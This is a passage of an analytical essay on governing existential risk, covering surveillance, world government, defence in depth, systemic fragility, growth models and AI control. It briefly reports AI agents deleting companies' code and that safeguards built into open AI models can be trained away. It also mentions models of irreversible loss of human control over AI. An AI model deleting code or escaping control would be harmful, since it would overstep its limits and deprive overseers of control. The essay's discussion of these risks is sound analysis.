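In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020), a philosopher who usually argues for much less government, sets out an argument for mass surveillance that he considers hard to answer. Technology tends to become more powerful and cheaper, and people can turn almost all of it to harmful ends. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people somebody will want to. Huemer doubts that controls on particular technologies will be enough, because nobody can foresee every method and because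 he thinks destroying things is generally cheaper than protecting them. He concludes that the remaining option is to monitor everyone constantly, especially government officials. Despite his title, he does not defend censorship or concentration camps, and he ends by asking readers for a better idea.

One reader answered that the state has been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said this did not solve the problem of dangerous individuals. He also responded to the suggestion that education or genetic alteration might make people less violent. He replied that evolution and culture already discourage suicide and murder. That makes both rare, but not rare enough if any one of eight billion people could kill everyone.

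His prediction assumes that individuals will keep gaining destructive power, although Hanson and Sandberg found no clear such trend so far. His objection to narrow controls also applies to monitoring, because people who cannot foresee a method of attack may not recognise the preparations for it. But unlike lists of banned materials, monitoring might catch plotters talking or writing about their aims, whatever method they choose.

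### The danger of a lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known warning about world government in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). He asked why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders did not want to rule as their predecessors had. Bad performance did not bring these regimes down, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved.

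Caplan attributes this loss of faith largely to the existence of freer and richer countries. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere lived better. A regime could cut itself off, but then it would fall behind its rivals and might become easy to conquer. A world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely, and its officials would have no better society to compare it with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who suffered under such a government would have nowhere else to go.

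Caplan does not think better surveillance would by itself make such a regime last longer. Earlier regimes kept people afraid without it, and the real danger to them came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify the doubters, psychiatric drugs that could make people docile, and life-extension technology that could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. Since he wrote in 2008, AI has made it harder to separate surveillance from tools for identifying doubters, because a system that records and understands everything officials say and write would be good at finding them.

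He also thinks totalitarian states are bad at noticing danger, because officials are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But once such a state takes a problem seriously, it can mobilise huge resources, as Stalin did to build the atomic bomb. A world tyranny might therefore deal well with the dangers its ruler believed in and badly with the rest.

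On the economics site Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5 per cent, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. The figure is useful mainly as a reminder to count the risk of tyranny as well as the risks a world government might reduce. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, a world government that raised the chance of tyranny by 3 percentage points would have to lower the other existential risks by more than 3 points to make people safer overall.

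Bostrom's replies are reasonable but do not remove the danger. He suggests that a careful surveillance project in calm times might prevent frightened governments from starting a worse one in a crisis. In correspondence with Caplan, he also suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that he worried about what it might become once no country remained outside it.

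### States as the source of the danger

Another objection is that governments have been the main killers and the main builders of weapons of mass destruction. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022) points out that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. Tabarrok expects that a world state would need nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep control, would look for new weapons to stay ahead of its subjects, and would suppress inventions that might shift power. He also doubts that it would use its powers well, because existing states worsen many problems they could fix, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels.

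The historical evidence supports only part of this. The Mongol conquests were wars, which a world government would be meant to end, and the superpowers built most of their weapons because they feared each other. A state without rivals would have less reason to build so many. But governments have also developed or used weapons against their own people. Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons at Halabja in 1988, and apartheid South Africa developed poisons to use against its opponents. Neither government had any reason to want a weapon that would kill everyone, including its own leaders, so these cases are better evidence that a world government might oppress or massacre people than that it might cause extinction.

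Commenters on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that Bostrom never wrote that a small probability of the hypothesis being true would justify watching everyone. Tabarrok admitted to some sloppy language, but noted that Bostrom's policy summary does say that a general ability to handle dangerous inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. He also argued that vaccines or protective equipment might work instead of surveillance. A commenter answered that Bostrom was discussing a technology that devastates civilization by default, and so had assumed that such defences would fail. The commenter was right about Bostrom's argument, but when a real discovery appears, nobody will know at first whether defences against it will fail.

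Another commenter suggested strong surveillance of a few activities during an unusually dangerous period, which governments could relax afterwards. Tabarrok replied that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back. He would rather speed up all technology so that antidotes arrive sooner. But as the same commenter pointed out, people can discover an antidote long before they have deployed it everywhere.

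### Emergency powers in humanity's name

Some scholars of international relations have asked who would get to declare the emergency. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed that security policy should aim to protect humankind as a whole, rather than a nation or individual people, from human-made threats. He wanted to do this through mutual restraint and resilience, a much milder programme than mass surveillance, and expected states and global institutions to act together over many generations.

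Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, praised Sears for making the idea explicit but were uneasy about it. Sears had drawn on a theory that governments can justify measures people would normally reject by calling something a threat to survival. Hobson and Corry warned that if the threatened party is "humanity", whoever speaks for humanity gains enormous power, and could pass off the interests of a few strong states as everybody's. They also distinguished a threat, such as an approaching army, from a risk, which is only a possibility of future harm. An emergency over an army ends when the army leaves, but one based on risk may never end, because there will always be some possibility that somebody will invent something terrible.

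This does not show that the risks are unreal, because a plague would be just as dangerous whatever the motives of those who warned about it. But it is a good reason to settle some questions before any emergency, such as who can declare one, what evidence they need and when their powers expire. The worry about strong states also applies to how the panopticon would be funded, since rich countries would be paying to watch poor ones.

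### Watching the bottlenecks

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, governments could track key materials and equipment, require suppliers to know their customers, and check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored companies, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA.

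Such monitoring invades far less privacy and produces far fewer false alarms. If a system wrongly flags one person in 1,000 each year, watching 8 billion people produces 8 million false alarms a year. Watching 180,000 specialists, roughly the number Sotos counted in genetics, produces 180, and investigators who understand the work could look into all of them. An order for part of a dangerous virus is also much clearer evidence than a video of somebody handling a test tube.

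Screening of DNA orders has not worked reliably so far. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI may make disguise easier. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that the suppliers' screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. That would stop most attackers, but a determined one could try several versions or look for a supplier that does not screen.

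Nielsen is extremely hesitant about mass surveillance, but he asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing at least as much freedom and privacy as people have today. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, little competition and few independent bodies sharing control. This gives him some hope, because it suggests obvious ways to improve them. Bostrom's "structured transparency" is a similar idea, in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information they need.

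SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, already does this on a small scale by checking orders for synthetic DNA without reading them. The supplier's computer scrambles short pieces of the requested sequence, several servers each apply part of a secret key, and the system compares the result with a scrambled list of hazards. This hides the order from the servers and the full list from the supplier, since the list could help an attacker.

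This works because the question is narrow and has a fairly definite answer. A similar guarantee would be much harder to give for a system meant to detect whether somebody is plotting, because people disagree about what counts as evidence. Cryptography also cannot stop a government from changing the list or replacing the software, so the guarantee depends on courts, independent inspectors and companies willing to refuse. Monitoring suppliers would not help against a weapon made of glass, metal and a battery, because there would be no specialist supplier to monitor.

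## Whether partial restraints add up over time

None of the restraints discussed so far is reliable enough alone. States cheat on treaties, defences arrive late, and surveillance misses people. But a danger usually has to get past several restraints, and even mediocre ones together can stop nearly everything if they fail for different reasons.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps one that has started from becoming global. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Treaties, bans and policing are mostly prevention; vaccines and quarantine are mostly response; and shelters, stored food and remote communities provide resilience.

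Let c be the probability that a danger gets past prevention, g the probability that it then becomes global, and e the probability that it then causes extinction. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of the three factors halves p, so money does the most good where halving a factor costs least. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for example, g is close to 1 and almost nothing can reduce it. It makes more sense to look for asteroids and deflect them, or to prepare to grow food without much sunlight. For most other dangers, each layer gets harder to improve as people spend more on it, so a large budget should usually be split among all three layers.

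How a danger grows affects which layer of defence can stop it. A pandemic spreads in many small steps, so people have many chances to respond. In a nuclear war started by a false alarm, a few people in a chain of command can cause enormous damage in one step. Response can then do little, so most of the protection has to come from prevention and resilience.

### When one event defeats several layers

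Suppose each of three layers fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now add a 2 per cent chance of a common-cause failure, a single event that disables all three. The total becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1 per cent,

about 21 times as high. Improving the layers separately now achieves very little. Halving each layer's own failure rate to 5 per cent only cuts the total from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent, while halving the chance of the common cause cuts it to 1.1 per cent.

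The formula p = c × g × e still holds, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. In this example each layer fails about 12 per cent of the time overall, but the second fails 25 per cent of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 70 per cent of the time when both have failed. Multiplying the three overall rates would give a total of 0.16 per cent, which is too low.

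Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of two airliners that collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. Aircraft normally taxied and took off on separate routes, but a terrorist bomb at another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that parked aircraft blocked the taxiway. The bomb had indirectly removed a safeguard that would have kept the two airliners apart.

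A war between great powers could weaken several restraints on catastrophe at once. Governments might leave treaties, stop sharing information about outbreaks and restart weapons programmes, and bombing might destroy vaccine factories. AI could have a similar effect by helping the same attacker design a pathogen, disguise the DNA order and disable hospital computers. An intelligent attacker can also arrange a common-cause failure by waiting until the defenders are busy with another disaster.

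Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken many defences "risk factors" and include bad global governance among them. They leave open whether it is better to reduce these factors or to prepare for particular dangers. Their model does not cover interactions between layers of defence, though these interactions can help or harm. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but make it harder for a terrorist to move around.

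### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that common-cause failures may become more likely even if nobody invents a black ball. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Useful inventions could make the world this fragile just by accumulating and coming to depend on one another.

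In his simplest model, a system stops if any of its parts fails. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N).

If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, a system that needs all its parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing if it has 10 parts, and about 63 per cent if it has 100. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, which can fail for all the neighbours at once.

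Manheim assumes that at least one critical system, such as agriculture, will keep giving up resilience for efficiency. He also assumes that society will not become rich enough to afford spare capacity everywhere, and that weaknesses will remain hard to find in advance. For fragility to end in collapse, he adds three conditions:

- People cannot go back to simpler technology, because they have scrapped the old equipment and lost the skills to use it.
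- Failures are rare enough that people build systems far too complex to maintain or replace before one fails.
- Failures spread from one system to another, or many systems depend on the same weak point.

His strongest evidence is for the last condition. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same second-level suppliers. Even competing products can share a weakness. The Spectre security flaws affected processors from several manufacturers because they all saved time by guessing which instructions would come next.

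Companies also have too little reason to fix such weaknesses. A company can lose no more than its own business, so it ignores most of the damage its failure would do to others. Manheim thinks moderate spending on reliability could even make matters worse, because it would prevent many of the small failures that warn people of a problem and let systems grow larger and more connected before a big failure.

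*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) reviews work arguing that crises are more likely to coincide as human activity grows, becomes more connected and loses diversity. It emphasises that the harm from a shock depends on how the global system responds, as well as on the shock itself.

These examples show that shared weaknesses are common, but not that they lead to collapse. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, yet most organizations recovered within days. Connections can also help with recovery, since a region whose harvest fails can import food. Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are robust because engineers designed them to be. His claim that collapse becomes almost certain also lacks a timescale, as does Bostrom's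 hypothesis.

Fragility seems more likely to cause devastation than extinction, because subsistence farmers and isolated communities depend much less on global systems. It could still contribute to extinction by weakening response and resilience after a disaster with another cause.

Manheim's remedies overlap only partly with Bostrom's. Limits on technological development and better global governance could help against fragility, but preventive policing and changing the motives of dangerous people would not, because a fragile system can fail without anyone intending harm. Manheim wants more investment in technologies that add resilience, and he wants researchers to consider what else would fail if a new technology did. He also recommends finding and reducing shared weaknesses, which takes few resources and is useful even if his hypothesis is false. Some of Bostrom's remedies could also increase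 fragility. Nielsen warns, for example, that surveillance which relies on one trusted authority creates a single point of failure.

### How risk accumulates

Natural limits, institutions and defences have to prevent catastrophe every year. If the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is a constant 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent but halves at the end of each century, the chance is about 82 per cent. The first century adds about 0.1 to the total hazard, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, and so on. This sum never exceeds about 0.2, so the chance of survival never falls below about exp(−0.2), or 82 per cent, however long the period.

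In the last column of the table, the risk falls more and more slowly. It halves after 100 years, again after another 200, again after another 400, and so on.

| Years from now | Risk stays at 0.1% a year | Risk halves every century | Risk falls more and more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 82% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 82% | 63% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 82% | 40% |

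In the last column the yearly risk approaches zero, but the total hazard still grows without limit, so a catastrophe happens eventually. For humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk must fall fast enough that the total hazard stays finite. Restraints that only hold the risk steady can delay a catastrophe for a long time, but people have to keep improving them for humanity to have that chance.

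### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect the risk to fall. In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, society can give up some consumption to make itself safer. If A is the level of technology and x the share of potential consumption that society actually consumes, then

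consumption = A × x, and yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β,

where k, α and β are constants. Better technology raises both potential consumption and danger. They assume that β is greater than α, which means that society can reduce the risk without becoming poorer if it spends all the gains from new technology on safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling A while keeping consumption constant means halving x. The risk then doubles because of the technology and falls to a quarter because of the spending, so overall it halves.

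A poor society consumes everything it can, and existential risk rises as technology advances. As people become richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they eventually start paying for safety and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

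Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number γ. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The risk then falls too slowly, as in the last column of the table, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, the risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ is less than 1, the risk levels off above zero, and catastrophe is again certain eventually.

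The model's illustrative example assumes γ = 1.5, economic growth of 2 per cent a year and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, even though the model favours growth.

Faster growth helps in this model partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a level carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over 100 years and about 5 per cent over 50. Staying for ever at a level with any annual risk makes catastrophe certain. Faster growth also brings forward the time when people are rich enough to pay for more safety. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimizes risk is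 typically positive and may easily be high.

The result changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Drawing ten balls from Bostrom's urn in one year may be just as risky as drawing them over ten years, in which case speed makes no difference. If experiments become more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth raises the total risk. Faster growth may instead lower the total risk if one safety measure can cover many experiments, as testing sewage for new germs does. If only development is dangerous, stopping it completely is safest.

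Growth can also raise the total risk when safety measures do not speed up with it. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule and divide the risk by roughly the square of the time elapsed. Humanity has a chance of surviving if dangerous technology grows like the square root of time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows like time to the power of 1.5. A general argument for growth doesn't justify speeding up one dangerous field while its safeguards improve no faster than before.

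The most doubtful assumption is that society chooses how much safety to buy as a single sensible planner would. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion, objected that fear of conquest can lead countries to fund dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". The Cold War supports this, since the United States became much richer while building thousands of nuclear weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also warns that poor coordination could prevent the decline in risk. Locking in the values of a powerful AI before anyone realizes that growth is making the world more dangerous could also prevent it.

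Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, and they do not oppose regulating risky technologies. Their argument depends on regulation becoming stricter as people get richer. They cite an estimate that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million, roughly a millionth of its output, specifically on reducing existential risk. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and most general spending on safety. Even a hundred times that amount would be far less than the United States alone spends on fire safety.

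### Whether AI leaves institutions time to adapt

If AI speeds up discovery, the danger may grow faster than the safeguards, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument against expecting AI to bring sudden change. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting organizations to adopt the product. Adoption is often the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators and cautious managers slow adoption further.

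Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to learn from failures. They want governments to focus on resilience, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because that would create single points of failure.

Nielsen worries that discovery could speed up long before most organizations change how they work. He also doubts that making AI models obedient will solve the problem. Companies already want obedient models because customers do, and better models speed up the discovery of dangerous things along with useful ones. Safeguards inside a model are often easy to remove. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly restore the missing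 ability with further training. Gene therapy researchers have a good reason to do so, since they need viruses that can enter human cells.

These arguments are partly compatible, because slow adoption can protect people from one danger while exposing them to another. It delays accidents in power stations and hospitals that would otherwise hand control to AI. It does much less to delay an attacker, who needs no approval from a regulator or a hospital board. It also delays defenders, who often have to persuade thousands of organizations to install a patch or clean their air.

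Software provides the clearest test in 2026. AI found flaws faster than maintainers patched them, which favours Nielsen's argument. However, attackers exploited about the same share of recorded flaws as before, and no catastrophe followed. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a new capability is still far from large-scale harm.

Some companies have also adopted AI faster than they have learned to manage it. RAND cites a Deloitte survey, published in 2026, in which only one in five companies said they had a mature model for governing AI agents. The survey covered companies that were already using AI and expanding their use of it, so it is weak evidence about the average company, but it does show that many firms have not waited until they could manage the technology. RAND also lists failures such as agents deleting companies' code, which are the kind of survivable accidents from which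 institutions usually learn.

People may have more time to respond to biological threats, because an attacker still has to do slow and difficult laboratory work. The trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage in that work is some evidence for this, but it tested models from mid-2025. The evidence from 2026 suggests that discovery can move faster than institutions where the work is digital and attackers can act on it quickly. It is much less clear that this has happened where people must build or grow something.

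Some people building AI now want to give institutions more time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

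Extra time helps only if people can use it to improve safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, advancing to a stronger system is dangerous, and so is each month spent operating an existing one. Slowing down alone spreads the same advance over more months, which adds to the danger from operating existing systems. A pause has to produce enough safety knowledge to offset this added danger.

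In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. A regulator wants to cap the risk in any month at about 1 per cent, but will accept a delay of no more than a year because a rival might catch up. To stay under the cap, safety research would have to reduce the danger of the final system 57-fold, which would take all the company's computing power for at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could meet both the cap and the deadline.

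One plan that can work is to do only safety research at first and then develop the technology along the original path. In the scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half, and can use some of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. These numbers are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

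Competition may also keep companies from waiting for safety to catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that face disaster if their technology gets too far ahead of safety. Even when safety progresses almost as fast as the companies can develop the technology, both may keep racing because each expects the other to. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. Better safety research may therefore not be enough without an agreement or law that makes waiting worthwhile.

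### Controlling AI and the need for coordination

Even if a company learned to control its AI perfectly, the world would still have other dangerous technologies to deal with. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this point about his own field in *Handling destructive technology* (2016). He argued that learning to control AI would only delay when the world has to coordinate, but that the work still seemed very valuable.

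Obedient AI would help people invent things, some of which might be extremely destructive. If the world never learns to coordinate well enough to stop people from using such inventions, one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe, whether or not AI was under control. If the world learns this before powerful AI arrives, it can prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled system. So on this argument, solving AI control affects whether a catastrophe happens only if the world learns to coordinate after powerful AI arrives but before the next such invention.

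The delay could be very valuable. Suppose the next dangerous invention is 50 years away, and that each year the world has a 1 per cent chance of setting up good enough coordination. It then has about a 40 per cent chance of being ready in time. If AI compresses those 50 years of invention into five, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. It returns to about 40 per cent if AI also speeds up coordination tenfold, by helping people to negotiate and verify agreements. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the value of controlling AI depends so much on whether institutions speed up along with discovery.

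Christiano's conclusion assumes that some future inventions will be manageable only through global coordination. Nielsen's view is similar, since he thinks a civilization has to solve the problem of safety over and over as new powers appear. But some defences can cover many inventions at once. Cleaning indoor air would protect people against airborne germs that nobody has designed yet, and countries could do it without a world authority. The more such defences people find, the less coordination they will need, although no known defence would offer similar protection against nuclear war.
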